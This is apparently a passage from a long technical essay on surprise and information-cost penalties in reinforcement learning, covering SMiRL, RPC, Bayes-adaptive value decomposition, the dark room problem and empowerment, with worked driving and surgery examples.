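With a budget of 0.02 nats per episode, the loss is at most 10% of R_max. If the discount factor is 0.99, an episode lasts about 100 steps on average, so this budget allows only 0.0002 nats per step. At 0.02 nats per step, the bound permits a loss of 100% of R_max, and at the 0.3 used for Walker it permits almost four times R_max. The bound therefore gives no assurance for any of the budgets in the experiments, and the evidence for good performance with missing observations is purely experimental.

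The formula also assumes that returns are never negative. If they can be, the range between the worst and best returns has to replace R_max. For a car that earns 100 for a journey and loses 10,000 in a crash, even 10% of that range is 1,010, about ten times the reward for the journey.

### Lower reward and less exploration

Eysenbach and colleagues name two main limitations. The first, which they think is probably unavoidable, is that agents with small budgets often earn less on the task they were trained for. You, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found evidence of this for RPC in *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning*, which compared it with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm that RPC builds on. In their own implementation, RPC had a lower average score than SAC on six of eight simulated control tasks, with 20 training runs each, though several of the differences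 were small.

You, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control*, found that RPC kept 74% of its reward when they halved the robot's mass, compared with 70% for SAC. But RPC scored only 53 on the humanoid walking task to begin with, compared with 317 for SAC, so keeping a larger share of its reward doesn't mean that it walks well. Both papers propose rival methods, so their versions of RPC may not be the best possible.

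The second limitation is that the most informative places to explore may be the hardest to compress. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek information while exploring and limit it only when improving its policy. For driverless cars and surgical robots, this would remove the penalty during exploration, when it is meant to protect them. The conflict is smaller if the agent explores in a simulator, where accidents do no physical harm, and the information cost applies only once the agent acts in the real world.

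### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Results from MTC, a method by You and colleagues, suggest that the loss of reward is avoidable. Its model predicts from several past steps instead of one, and it penalizes unpredictable actions as well as unpredictable representations. It had a higher average score than SAC on seven of the eight tasks and was more robust to noise. A longer history would be useful behind the erratic van, because a single position reveals little about the driver's habits. The method introduced in *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning* penalizes only unpredictable actions, which makes the robot's own behaviour more regular but gives it less direct reason to avoid erratic neighbours.

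You et al. also show that the total charge in RPC is not always an upper limit on the mutual information between the states and their representations, although it is supposed to be. A later state can carry information about an earlier representation, because that representation influenced the actions in between. The charge still measures how far the model's predictions are from the encoder's readings, and the bound on acting blind depends only on that.

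More recent work has mostly moved away from this kind of prediction. *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) returns to the older penalty on the information shared between states and actions, using it to model decision-makers with limited resources. As the penalty increases, the agent uses the same few actions in many different states. *IIB-LPO* (2026) and *Long Live The Balance* (2026) use bottlenecks to train language models on reasoning problems. They weigh how much information a chain of reasoning retains about the question against how much it contributes to the answer. This trade-off is unrelated to physical danger.

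### Information cost compared with negative surprise

SMiRL scores a state by how common it has been in the episode. RPC compares two estimates of the same representation, one from before the observation and one from after it. The difference shows up in the example of the gap to the vehicle in front. Suppose that the encoder reads the gap with a blur of 4 m, and that the model knows the average gap and how much it varies, but cannot predict the variation from step to step. The average information cost per step, in nats, is then

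½ log(1 + σ²/4²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the gap in metres. The cost is 0.11 nats behind the steady vehicle (σ = 2) and 0.59 behind the van (σ = 6). SMiRL's penalties were 2.1 and 3.2 nats, so the van stands out more clearly with RPC, at least in relative terms.

RPC also avoids the problem that could keep a SMiRL car behind the van. If the car drops back to a steady gap of 40 m, the cost returns to 0.11 nats as soon as the model's predictions match the new gap, because the model predicts each step from the one before. The unit of measurement does not affect the cost, since rescaling the representation changes both logarithms by the same amount.

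But RPC, unlike SMiRL, lets the agent lower its penalty by encoding less about what it observes. If the encoder blurs the gap to the van by 20 m instead of 4 m, the penalty for following the van is only 0.04 nats a step. If it ignores the van, the penalty is zero, but the car is in as much danger as before. Only the task reward trains the encoder to keep track of the van. A car that has never lost reward through a collision may have little use for the van's exact position, so the penalty could disappear before the first accident, when the car most needs it. The early crashes in the passing task are consistent with this, although Eysenbach and colleagues do not report what the encoder had learnt at that stage.

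An engineer could prevent this by requiring the agent's representation to include certain information, such as the positions of nearby vehicles to within a metre. The van's swerves would then add to the car's information cost whether or not the car had ever crashed. In surgery, the required information might be the position of the instrument relative to the nearest blood vessel. As with the variables in SMiRL's density, someone would have to decide beforehand what the agent must not ignore.

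## How a penalty corrects an overestimated value

SMiRL was designed to produce an agent that keeps its surroundings orderly, and RPC to produce one that needs little information. Lidayan and colleagues explain both penalties differently. In their account, an agent that has never had an accident can value dangerous places too highly, and a penalty on unpredictability helps by lowering that value. They judge whether a value is too high by comparing it with the value an ideal learner would assign, where an ideal learner starts with sound knowledge of the domain and plans for everything it might still find out.

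### A decision process that includes the agent's knowledge

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state and reward are fixed, but the agent may not know them. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP) makes this ignorance part of the problem. Its state is a pair (s, h), where s is the physical state, such as the positions of the vehicles, and h is the history of all states, actions and rewards so far. The ideal learner begins with a prior p(M), which gives a probability to each environment M that it might be in, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

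p(M | h) ∝ p(h | M) p(M)

The learner raises the probability of environments under which the observed history was likely. To forecast the next state, it averages the forecasts from all possible environments, weighted by these probabilities.

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, point out that the rules of this larger process are known even when those of the real environment are not. In principle, one can therefore solve it like any other decision process. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

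V*(s, h) = maxₐ [R(s, h, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, h, a) V*(s′, h′)]

where R is the expected reward given the history, and h′ is the history h extended by the action and its result. Because h′ appears on the right-hand side, the value of an action includes the benefit of what the agent will learn from it. A learning algorithm is then just a policy for the larger process, and the best policy is the best possible learner for that prior.

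In the caterpillar problem, eating at the weed yields 21 per step and moving subtracts 5. The bush has a 0.1 probability of yielding 150 per step, and otherwise yields nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, staying at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420, while trying the bush first, with the option of returning, is worth about 600. With γ = 0.8, trying the bush is worth 100.5 and staying is worth 105, so even an ideal caterpillar stays at the weed and never learns what the bush yields.

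Nobody can solve such a process exactly for a car. If the car had five possible actions and each had ten possible results, there would be about 10¹⁷ histories after ten steps, or one second of driving. Guez and colleagues approximate the solution by simulating the future in environments drawn at random from the agent's beliefs. Lidayan and colleagues use the solution to work out which errors ordinary algorithms make, without trying to compute it for realistic tasks.

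### Value of opportunity and value of information

Let h₀ be the history at the start, before the agent has learnt anything. Lidayan and colleagues split the value of a state into two parts:

- The value of opportunity is V*(s, h₀), the best expected return from the physical state given only the knowledge held before learning began.
- The value of information is V*(s, h) − V*(s, h₀), the increase in expected return due to what the agent has learnt so far.

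The two parts add up to V*(s, h) by definition, so the split is a way of sorting errors, not an empirical claim.

At the start, the weed has a value of opportunity of 600 and a value of information of zero. If the caterpillar finds the bush bare and returns, the weed is worth 420, so the value of information is −180. If it finds food on the bush, being at the weed is worth 2,845 because the caterpillar can go back to the bush, so the value of information is 2,245. Bad news has a negative value under this definition, but the average over both outcomes is positive, at about 62.

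A position just behind a weaving van has a low value of opportunity for a car, because anyone who knows traffic would expect trouble there. Lidayan and colleagues give the similar example of a cliff edge, which an agent may overvalue until it first falls.

Ordinary algorithms can get both parts wrong. Many of them act as if they would never learn anything more, and so underestimate the value of information. Even with the correct prior, such an agent would never make the trip, because it would compare staying at the weed forever, worth 420, with staying at the bush forever, worth 280 on average.

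Errors about opportunity come from missing prior knowledge. A neural network's first estimates come from its random initial weights, and it is hard to program knowledge of traffic into those weights.

### Regret comes from wrong choices

Regret is the return that an agent loses, compared with the best possible learner, while it learns. Lidayan and colleagues express it as a sum over the agent's own decisions:

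regret = E[Σ γᵗ (V*(sₜ, hₜ) − Q*(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ))]

Here aₜ is the action the agent estimates to be best, and Q* is the true value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. Each term is the value lost by choosing aₜ instead of the best action. The formula applies an older result, the performance difference lemma, to the BAMDP.

The caterpillar that never leaves the weed provides a check. At each step, the best action is worth 600, while staying for one more step and then acting ideally is worth 21 + 0.95 × 600 = 591. Staying therefore loses 9 per step. The discounted losses add up to 9/0.05 = 180, which is the difference between the ideal return of 600 and the caterpillar's return of 420.

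A wrong estimate therefore adds to regret only if it leads to a worse action. This makes a crude penalty more plausible as a remedy, because it only has to rank the actions correctly, not make their values accurate. But a penalty that reverses a correct ranking increases regret. Expected regret is also an average over all the environments in the prior, so a penalty that reduces it across a whole city may still increase regret on a particular street.

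### Why both penalties belong in the same class

Lidayan and colleagues classify pseudo-rewards by the error they correct:

| Error in the agent's estimates | Pseudo-rewards that can correct it |
|---|---|
| Opportunity too low | Bonuses for approaching a goal, reaching a subgoal or keeping the ball |
| Opportunity too high | Negative surprise, information cost |
| Information too low | Bonuses for prediction error, varied actions, learning progress, new skills or information gain |
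| Information too low and opportunity too high | Empowerment |

Negative surprise and information cost are in the same row because both make an agent act as if it had known from the start that unpredictable places are bad, and neither rewards it for what it has learnt.

The classification helps explain why surprise can reasonably be either rewarded or penalized. A curiosity bonus compensates for an agent's neglect of information, while a surprise penalty compensates for its ignorance of danger. An agent can have both faults at once. Near the van, for example, a car may underestimate how much it would learn and overestimate the reward it would receive. A bonus and a penalty on the same surprise would only cancel out, so an engineer has to judge which error matters more or measure learning and danger separately.

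Empowerment, the last entry in the table, combines a bonus and a penalty. It is the mutual information between the agent's action a and the next state s′:

I(s′; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, s′)

The first term rewards varied actions. The second penalizes states where the result doesn't reveal which action the agent took, as when a predator has caught the agent and its actions no longer affect what happens. Lidayan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents with this reward avoided predators and barricaded themselves against flowing lava, even if that meant retreating to a tiny corner.

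Treating negative surprise and information cost as corrections to an overestimated value reinterprets both penalties, and it applies only if there is a task reward to estimate. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes pseudo-rewards that add to the task reward from those that replace it. SMiRL in its pure form replaces the task reward, so its successes in Tetris and Doom are only indirect evidence that a penalty can correct a car's estimate of its task return.

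### The two conditions

Lidayan and colleagues argue that the penalties are beneficial under two assumptions:

1. Unpredictable situations are undesirable in the domain.
2. The learning algorithm does not expect danger in unpredictable states beforehand, and so overestimates the value of opportunity of exploring them.

Their examples are the dangers of driving near erratic vehicles and using unreliable surgical techniques. They accept that an agent could instead learn to avoid such situations from accidents, but consider this very damaging in the real world. If both assumptions hold, the penalty brings the agent's estimates closer to the true values.

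The two examples differ in when the warning arrives. A car can see a van weaving from a distance and fall back. A surgical technique's unreliability shows up only in the results of the robot's own actions, so a robot that scores only the states it has reached would have to try the technique before receiving a penalty. To avoid that first attempt, it would need a model that already forecasts a wide range of outcomes for the technique, perhaps from simulation or records of earlier operations.

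Another difficulty with surgery is that the same trials teach a model how much outcomes vary and teach the agent how good they are on average, so the penalty has little left to correct. The penalty is most useful when small variations are common and serious harm is rare. For example, the depth of a cut might vary by a millimetre between attempts, long before any cut reaches an artery.

According to Lidayan and colleagues, negative surprise assumes that surprise almost always correlates well with negative outcomes on the trajectories the agent experiences. This assumption would fail if a taxi's surprise came mainly from the adverts in Times Square. The researchers don't say how strong the correlation has to be. The correlation can change as the agent learns, because a car that has learnt to avoid erratic vehicles will meet a larger share of its surprises in harmless places.

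### An invented example with two routes

As an invented example, suppose a car can choose between two routes. The route past erratic traffic usually gives a reward of 10, but with a probability of 0.01 it ends in a crash, which gives −490. Its true average reward is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 490 = 5. The calm route always gives 8, so each trip past the erratic traffic adds 3 to the car's regret.

Before any crash, every trip past the erratic traffic has paid 10, so the car values that route at 10 and prefers it. Now suppose that the erratic route has an average surprise of 3.0 nats per trip and the calm route 0.5, and that the car pays a price η for each nat. It switches to the calm route if

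10 − 3.0η < 8 − 0.5η

which means that η must be above 0.8. The table shows the values for a price of 1 per nat:

| | Past erratic traffic | Calm route |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 5 | 8 |
| Car's estimate before any crash | 10 | 8 |
| Estimate minus the penalty | 7 | 7.5 |

The penalized values are still wrong, but they are in the right order, so the car's regret on later trips is zero.

The car may need several trips past the erratic traffic before its model can estimate how surprising that traffic is. If this takes ten trips, about one car in ten will crash during them (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%). The penalty then prevents some first accidents but not all. It prevents more if the car has already learnt about erratic drivers in safer conditions, such as at low speed or in a simulator.

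In this example, the penalty leads to the right choice even though surprise barely correlates with return over single trips. If the car takes each route half the time, the correlation is only −0.04, because 99 out of 100 trips past the erratic traffic end well. The assumption about correlation therefore only has to hold for the average outcome of a situation.

Before the first crash, every surprising trip in the car's records has had a reward of 10 and every calm trip a reward of 8, so surprise is positively correlated with reward. The car therefore cannot learn from its own experience that surprise is a sign of danger. Whoever adds the penalty has to know this from another source, such as accident statistics.

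### What a prior would do instead

An ideal learner would not need the penalty, because its prior would already account for the danger. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as an advantage of the BAMDP, which can use knowledge about the environment directly in planning.

One simple kind of prior is a set of imaginary observations, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls pseudo counts. Suppose the car starts with 100 imaginary trips past erratic traffic, one of which ended in a crash. After ten real trips without a crash, it estimates the risk at 1 in 110 and the value of the route at about 5.5. It would need more than 150 safe trips to value the route above 8. Without this prior, the car would value the route at 10 after a single safe trip.

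Evidence can override the prior, but not a fixed penalty on inherent randomness. If the erratic traffic turned out to be harmless, the car with the prior would eventually take the faster route, but the penalized car would keep avoiding it as long as the traffic stayed unpredictable.

Guez and colleagues warn that sophisticated prior knowledge is hard to translate into an exploration bonus, and that an agent's early behaviour is very sensitive to the exact bonus. The warning seems to apply to penalties too. In the example, the car still takes the dangerous route when the penalty is 0.79 per nat but avoids it at 0.81. The case for a penalty is therefore mainly practical, because subtracting a number from the reward is much easier than building the right prior into a neural network.

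### If the agent already expects danger

If the car has already learned the crash risk, perhaps from recorded accidents, and correctly values the erratic route at 5, the penalty counts that risk a second time. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the erratic route appears to be worth 2 and the calm route 7.5. The double counting does no harm here because the calm route was already the better one.

The result changes if the calm route is a long detour that yields a reward of only 4. The erratic route, with its true average of 5, is then the better choice despite the occasional crash. After the penalty, the car with accurate estimates values the erratic route at 2 and the detour at 3.5, so it takes the detour and loses 1 per trip. A car whose estimates leave out the crash risk values them at 7 and 3.5, so it correctly takes the erratic route. The same penalty harms only the car with accurate estimates,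 which is why Lidayan and colleagues need their assumption about the algorithm as well as the one about the domain.

This assumption is hard to check. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that the optimal value and its two parts are generally impossible to compute, so they offer principles for designing pseudo-rewards rather than a formula for the best one. In a simulator, an engineer could at least compare the agent's estimate of its return near an erratic vehicle with the average return over many simulated trips. If the two agree, there is no overestimate for the penalty to correct.

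The right penalty can also change during training. After a car has crashed several times, its value estimates already reflect the danger, so a penalty that was right at the start may make it too cautious.

### If the crash itself is the first surprise

The two-route example assumes that the erratic vehicles surprise the car on ordinary trips. If the dangerous route instead looks as orderly as the calm one until a crash, both have a surprise of 0.5 nats. Before the first crash, the penalty then lowers both values by the same amount, and the car takes the dangerous route however heavily the penalty is weighted.

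When the crash happens, the penalty adds almost nothing to the loss. If the model had given the crash a probability of 0.01, the surprise is 4.6 nats. With a penalty of 1 per nat, this increases the loss of 490 by less than 1%.

A penalty on the entropy of the forecast would apply before the crash, but a 1% chance of a crash contributes only 0.056 nats, so the penalty would have to exceed about 36 per nat to change the choice of route. At that rate, the ordinary entropy of 0.5 nats on either route would incur a penalty of 18, which is more than the reward for the trip, and the car would do better to stay parked. In any case, a car whose model gives the correct crash probability can calculate the true value of the route without a penalty.

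The penalty therefore works by treating frequent, harmless surprises as a sign of rare, harmful ones. It helps with the weaving van, which swerves many times for every collision. It helps little with a tyre that bursts without warning or a child who runs out from behind a parked car, unless something about the place was already hard to predict.

### Experiments on other pseudo-rewards

Lidayan and colleagues support this part of their paper with argument and examples, but none of their experiments uses negative surprise or information cost. They test bonuses, including ones for curiosity, varied actions and moving away from the bottom of a valley. They mainly aim to show that certain pseudo-rewards can guide an agent without changing which behaviour is best.

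The curiosity experiment is the most relevant to unpredictability. The agent starts at one end of a row of eight states, and the reward is at the other. In two states near the start, the agent can "watch TV", which moves it at random between them. With a large enough curiosity bonus, the agent reliably learnt to watch TV and earned almost none of the real reward. A redesigned bonus avoided this and helped the agent find the reward sooner. It raised the agent's estimate of the value of exploring further long before any reward had come from doing so.

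This experiment is evidence that a pseudo-reward can change an agent's value estimates before the task reward does, as a penalty would also have to do. But the pseudo-reward raised the estimated value of a good place, and a penalty has to lower the estimated value of a bad one. A direct test would replace the distant reward with a rare, severe accident, surround it with unpredictable but harmless events, and count how many agents turn back before their first accident.

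## When unpredictability does not mean danger

A surprise penalty is useful only where unpredictable situations are undesirable, and much of what a car cannot predict is harmless. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi whose penalty covers everything its cameras record, including the adverts in Times Square. The square may be safe and popular, but the taxi cannot predict the next advert, so it receives a high penalty on every visit and makes needless detours.

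Suppose the busy route in the two-route example has no crash risk, so that it gives a reward of 10 on every trip, and its 3.0 nats of surprise come from advertising screens instead of erratic drivers. The calm route still gives 8, with 0.5 nats. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the penalized values are 7 and 7.5, as before, so the taxi takes the calm route and earns 2 less reward than it could on every trip. More driving does not correct the mistake, because each new advert is as unpredictable as the last.

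When the busy route was dangerous, the same penalty saved the car 3 per trip. An engineer who cannot tell dangerous busy routes from harmless ones therefore gains from the penalty only if more than 40% of busy routes are dangerous. The threshold rises over a longer period, because a car without the penalty can learn from a crash, but the penalized taxi never learns that a harmless route is safe. If one crash makes the unpenalized car avoid a dangerous route permanently, it loses about 300 there (3 per trip for an average of 100 trips). Over 1,000 trips, the penalized taxi loses 2,000 on a harmless route, so the penalty would help only if more than 87% of busy routes were dangerous. Both thresholds would be lower if the car lost more than 490 in a crash.

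### Choosing what to measure

Lidayan and colleagues propose penalizing surprise only about things that could cause accidents, such as the positions of other vehicles. If the model forecasts vehicles and screens separately, the total surprise is the sum of the two, and the engineer can leave out the screens' share. Suppose the screens account for 2.6 of the 3.0 nats in Times Square and 0.1 of the 0.5 on the calm route. Without them, the penalized values are 9.6 for Times Square and 7.6 for the calm route, so the taxi drives through the square. If the 2.6 nats come from erratic vehicles instead, all 3.0 nats in Times Square count, so the values are 7 and 7.6, and the taxi still takes the calm route.

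This remedy gives up part of the penalty's appeal, that nobody had to tell the agent where the danger lies. The engineer still has less to do than with a conventional penalty, because they need to specify only that the positions of vehicles matter, not which positions are dangerous. But a list of what matters can have gaps. One that covers only vehicles leaves out a child on the pavement and a ladder on the road. In surgery, an engineer might exclude changes in colour because the instrument's lamp causes glare, and so stop the agent from responding to an early sign of bleeding.

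The agent could instead learn what to ignore. In the curiosity method ICM, as Lidayan and colleagues describe it, an encoder learns to extract features that let a second model infer the agent's last action. This training does not reward the encoder for keeping anything the agent cannot influence. A penalty based on these features would ignore the adverts, because steering does not change them. It might also ignore the weaving van, because random swerving reveals little about the driverless car's last action. The penalty would still apply to a harmless screen that changes whenever the agent presses a button, the kind that traps the curiosity method.

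RPC's encoder instead keeps whatever helps the agent earn its task reward, so it too would drop the adverts, and perhaps the van until the first crash. Neither criterion identifies danger in advance, so a learnt representation can lose signs of danger along with irrelevant detail.

Another option is to score how familiar an image is instead of how well the agent predicted it. The agent would then soon stop being penalised for seeing a screen that shows the same ten adverts in random order, but not for seeing one that keeps showing new adverts. Curiosity methods have a corresponding problem, which Lidayan and colleagues call the "infinite TV problem".

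### The dark room

A penalty on surprise can drive an agent away from a good place where the surprises are harmless, and it can also keep the agent in a useless place where nothing surprising happens. Lidayan and colleagues note that an agent rewarded for accurate predictions may sit in front of a blank wall forever. This is the dark room problem, which critics first raised against Friston's free energy principle.

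*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the problem as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, poses a dilemma. If surprise depends only on how often each sensation occurs, the best policy is to find the least stimulating place and stay there. If organisms can interpret their sensations through any model, the problem disappears, but the theory then seems true by definition.

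Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise always depends on a model. Organisms minimize H(s | m), their average surprise given a model m, rather than H(s), the entropy of the sensations alone, which a dark room would minimize. Most animals' models evolved in a rich and changing world, so they give a long stay in the dark a low probability. Friston, Thornton and Clark compare this to arriving at a football match and finding the ground empty, which is very surprising even though there is little to see. Some animals live in caves, and their models predict darkness.

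The reply would work for a car, but the model would need a lot of detail about driving. Suppose the car's model expects a speed of 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. Standing still is then five standard deviations from the expected speed and adds 12.5 nats to the surprise at every step, which would push a parked car to start driving. The same penalty would apply at every red light. To avoid that, the model would have to specify when a car ought to stand still, and with enough such detail it becomes a description of competent driving.

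Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, make a similar complaint about the theory of the mind. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't stay in them, one can explain any behaviour in the same way. People dance, for instance, because they predict that they won't stay still. Two replies appeared in the same year:

- Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, argue that organisms hold certain favourable predictions very firmly. An animal's body predicts adequate blood sugar even during a famine, so the animal looks for food instead of revising the prediction.
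- Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which minimizes surprise over a long period has to learn about its surroundings. It leaves the room because what it learns outside will reduce its surprise later.

In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone argue that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants, so the first reply brings back the desires that the theory was meant to replace. They object to the second reply because "a long period" could mean a day or a lifetime. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* adds that, under the first reply, an animal at home in the dark would have to be optimistic about sitting there.

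These objections are serious for a theory meant to explain all behaviour by one principle, but they matter less for a car. An engineer can give the car something like a desire through a task reward, and can set how far ahead it looks with the discount factor. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* solves the dark room problem in much the same way, by giving the agent preferences about what it will observe.

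With a task reward, whether the car stays in the dark room depends on η, the penalty per nat of surprise. If a parked car earns no reward and sees nothing surprising, its value is zero. The calm route has a value of 8 − 0.5η, so the car prefers to stay parked only if η is above 16. The limit is much lower if the reward comes late. Suppose the trip takes 100 steps, the surprise is spread evenly over them, and the car receives its 8 only on arrival. With a discount factor of 0.95, the car stays parked if η is above about 0.5. Pure SMiRL has no task reward, so the car prefers to stay parked at any positive η.

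*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents that maximize any internal reward. On this view, every state with a high internal reward is a potential dark room, and an agent may exploit weaknesses in its design to reach it. This is an argument by analogy, and no experiment supports it.

### Danger that is easy to predict

Sun and Firestone also point out a problem with pessimistic predictions. If people acted to make their predictions come true, someone who expects to drink too much this evening would drink all the more. But people often act to prevent what they predict. A surprise penalty creates the same problem for a car. If the car's model puts the chance of a crash at 90%, crashing has a surprise of 0.1 nats and escaping has a surprise of 2.3 nats, so the penalty is larger for escaping.

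The penalty's average size is no better as a guide. The average surprise from a possible fall depends on its probability as follows:

| Chance of a fall | Average surprise (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.06 |

The penalty is the same for a 1% risk as for a 99% risk, so a robot with an even chance of falling could reduce its penalty by moving closer to the edge. In Lidayan and colleagues' icy cliff example, walking near the edge always carries a high chance of injury, yet a surprise penalty may fail to mark the area as low in value.

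Many dangers in surgery are predictable. A robot's model may forecast with near certainty that a cut at a given depth will open an artery, and the more accurate the model, the smaller the penalty. Sun and Firestone cite a similar point by the philosopher Colin Klein, that someone who stays in the dark room can easily predict that they will grow hungrier and then die.

Familiarity makes surprise a worse measure of danger. An agent's first walk along a cliff may be surprising because the place is new. After many uneventful walks, the route is no longer surprising, but a fall would be just as harmful.

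An ordinary penalty works better for hazards an engineer can describe, such as a joint limit, a cliff or an artery on a scan, because it does not depend on the hazard being unpredictable. Lidayan and colleagues put the penalty for bending a robot's joint too far in the same class as negative surprise. The surprise penalty then only has to cover hazards that nobody listed but that can be detected by their irregular behaviour.

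### Safe places that are merely new

Suppose a safe, fast new bypass opens, with a reward of 10 per trip. The car has never driven it, so the first trip has a surprise of 3.0 nats, which halves with every further trip. With a penalty of 1 per nat, the first trip is worth 7 and the second 8.5, for a total of 15.5. Two trips on the calm route are worth 15, so a car that planned for its own learning would try the bypass. A car that compares only the next trip chooses the calm route, because 7.5 is more than 7. It never makes the trips that would reduce the surprise, so it keeps losing 2 per trip.

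A penalty that covers only inherent randomness would avoid this problem, because the surprise on the bypass comes from the car's lack of experience. To separate randomness from inexperience, the agent needs an estimate of its model uncertainty. One method is to train an ensemble, a group of models of the same environment, and measure how much their forecasts differ. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses such a measure to find places where its agent still has something to learn.

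For example, suppose one model puts the chance that a tram will stop at a junction at 90% and another puts it at 10%. Their average forecast is 50%, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, but each separate forecast has an entropy of only 0.325 nats. The difference of 0.368 nats comes from the gap between the two forecasts and measures model uncertainty. At the amber light, both models put the chance of braking at 50%. The entropy of the average is again 0.693 nats, but the forecasts are identical, so all of it counts as inherent randomness.

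The method fails if all the models have the same gap in their training data. Models trained only on dry roads may all make the same wrong prediction about how the car will brake on ice.

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty doesn't help with the taxi either, because the adverts are inherently random. The table compares this remedy with the choice of variables, assuming that the agent already knows the cliff well and that the engineer counts a tram as a vehicle.

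| Situation | Penalty on all surprise | Only on surprise about vehicles | Only on inherent randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing adverts (safe) | Yes | No | Yes |
| New tram (safe) | At first | At first | No |
| Erratic van (dangerous) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cliff edge (dangerous) | No | No | No |

A penalty only on inherent randomness in the movement of vehicles would give the right result in every row except the last, but it would also remove the agent's caution about unfamiliar dangers. A surgical robot that meets an unusual arrangement of blood vessels faces model uncertainty, which ought to be penalized. Whether unfamiliarity indicates danger depends on the domain and cannot be determined from a measure of uncertainty.

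### Agents that choose between seeking and avoiding surprise

If a penalty for surprise suits some environments and a bonus suits others, an agent might learn for itself which to use. Earlier methods alternated between penalty and bonus on a fixed schedule. S-Adapt, the method of Hugessen and colleagues, treats the choice as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler learning which of two slot machines pays more. One option rewards the agent for surprise during the next episode, and the other penalizes it.

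The difficulty is what should count as a payout, since the agent receives no task reward. Hugessen and colleagues use the relative difference between the entropy H of the states in the episode and the entropy H₀ that an agent acting at random produces:

f = |H − H₀| / H₀

A random agent does not respond to what it observes, so a large difference between its entropy and the trained agent's, in either direction, suggests that the trained agent has some control over its surroundings. If the random agent's entropy is 10 nats, an episode of avoiding surprise that ends at 9 scores 0.1, and an episode of seeking surprise that ends at 14 scores 0.4. The bandit then favours seeking surprise, but it keeps testing both options because it adds a bonus for the one it has tried less often. The policy receives the current choice as part of its input, because the same state can earn either a reward or a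 penalty depending on that choice.

In results averaged over five training runs per environment, the bandit usually found the direction in which the agent had more influence. In the static maze, it chose to seek surprise, and the agent consistently reached the goal. In Tetris, it chose to avoid surprise, and the agent survived. It also chose to avoid surprise on the large butterfly map, where the agent caught more than half of the butterflies. In a simplified version of Freeway, the agent did about as well as one trained on the game's own reward. In the original Freeway, it did slightly better than an agent that only sought surprise, but worse than one trained on the reward.

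However, an agent can have a large influence on entropy and still perform poorly. When Hugessen and colleagues filled the large map with butterflies, even a random agent caught many of them, so catching the rest changed the entropy only a little, while avoiding them changed it more. S-Adapt therefore sought surprise and learned to avoid the butterflies, which gave it a low score. At medium densities, it switched between seeking and avoiding surprise.

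The same thing could happen on the road. In a simulator, a car that steers at random soon hits a kerb, so its position varies little. A car that roams widely differs from this random car far more than a car that drives cautiously in a small area does, so a bandit that measured position would favour seeking surprise, however dangerous the roads were. The bandit would also need to try both seeking and avoiding surprise before it could compare them, so a real car would have to spend some of its journeys looking for surprises. The erratic van would be among the easiest to find.

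### Information capture

Rhinehart and colleagues try to remove the agent's incentive to stay in a dark room. Their method, IC2 (intrinsic control via information capture), also penalizes unpredictability, but includes the unpredictability of things the agent cannot currently see. The agent trains a model that maintains a belief, or set of probabilities, about the whole environment. When a goat wanders out of view, the belief about its position becomes less certain. The agent can reduce this uncertainty by finding the goat and keep it low by fencing the goat in.

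The researchers illustrate the idea with two rooms. One is empty, and two particles move about in the other. The agent sees only a small area around itself, but it can stop a particle by tagging it. The researchers compared three objectives:

- An agent that minimized surprise in its observations, as SMiRL does, often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving.
- An agent rewarded for information about the state of the environment found the particles and watched them, but did not stop them.
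- The IC2 agent found the particles and stopped them.

A small calculation shows why the last two differ. Suppose a particle can be in any of 16 places. An agent in the empty room has an uncertainty of log 16, or 2.8 nats, about the particle's position. An agent that follows the particle always knows where it is, so its uncertainty at any moment is zero. But IC2 averages the beliefs over the whole episode and then takes the entropy of the average. A moving particle visits all 16 places, so the result is still 2.8 nats even if the agent watches it constantly. The result is close to zero only if the particle stays in one place.

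For a car, this would correct a weakness of the surprise penalty. A cyclist who disappears behind a lorry causes no surprise while out of sight, but under IC2 the growing uncertainty about where the cyclist is would give the car a reason to slow down until it could see.

The method is hard to use on a road for two reasons. First, a car cannot tag other vehicles, and boxing them in, the nearest equivalent, would be dangerous. A surgical robot has better options, since clamping a vessel or holding tissue still is often part of the operation. Second, the model has to represent an object before the agent has any reason to control it, so IC2 trains a separate exploration policy that seeks out situations where the ensemble's forecasts differ. A penalty is supposed to keep an untrained car away from such unfamiliar situations, so this part of the training would have to take place in a simulator.

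### Empowerment

Empowerment avoids several of these problems without needing a list of relevant variables. It is based on the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, and researchers usually define it as the maximum of that mutual information over all ways of choosing actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about.

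In Times Square, a taxi that can turn left, turn right or go straight on has an empowerment of log 3, or 1.1 nats. The adverts do not change this, because they are the same whichever way the taxi turns. An agent would have very little empowerment if it were shut in a dark room, so it has a reason to stay out.

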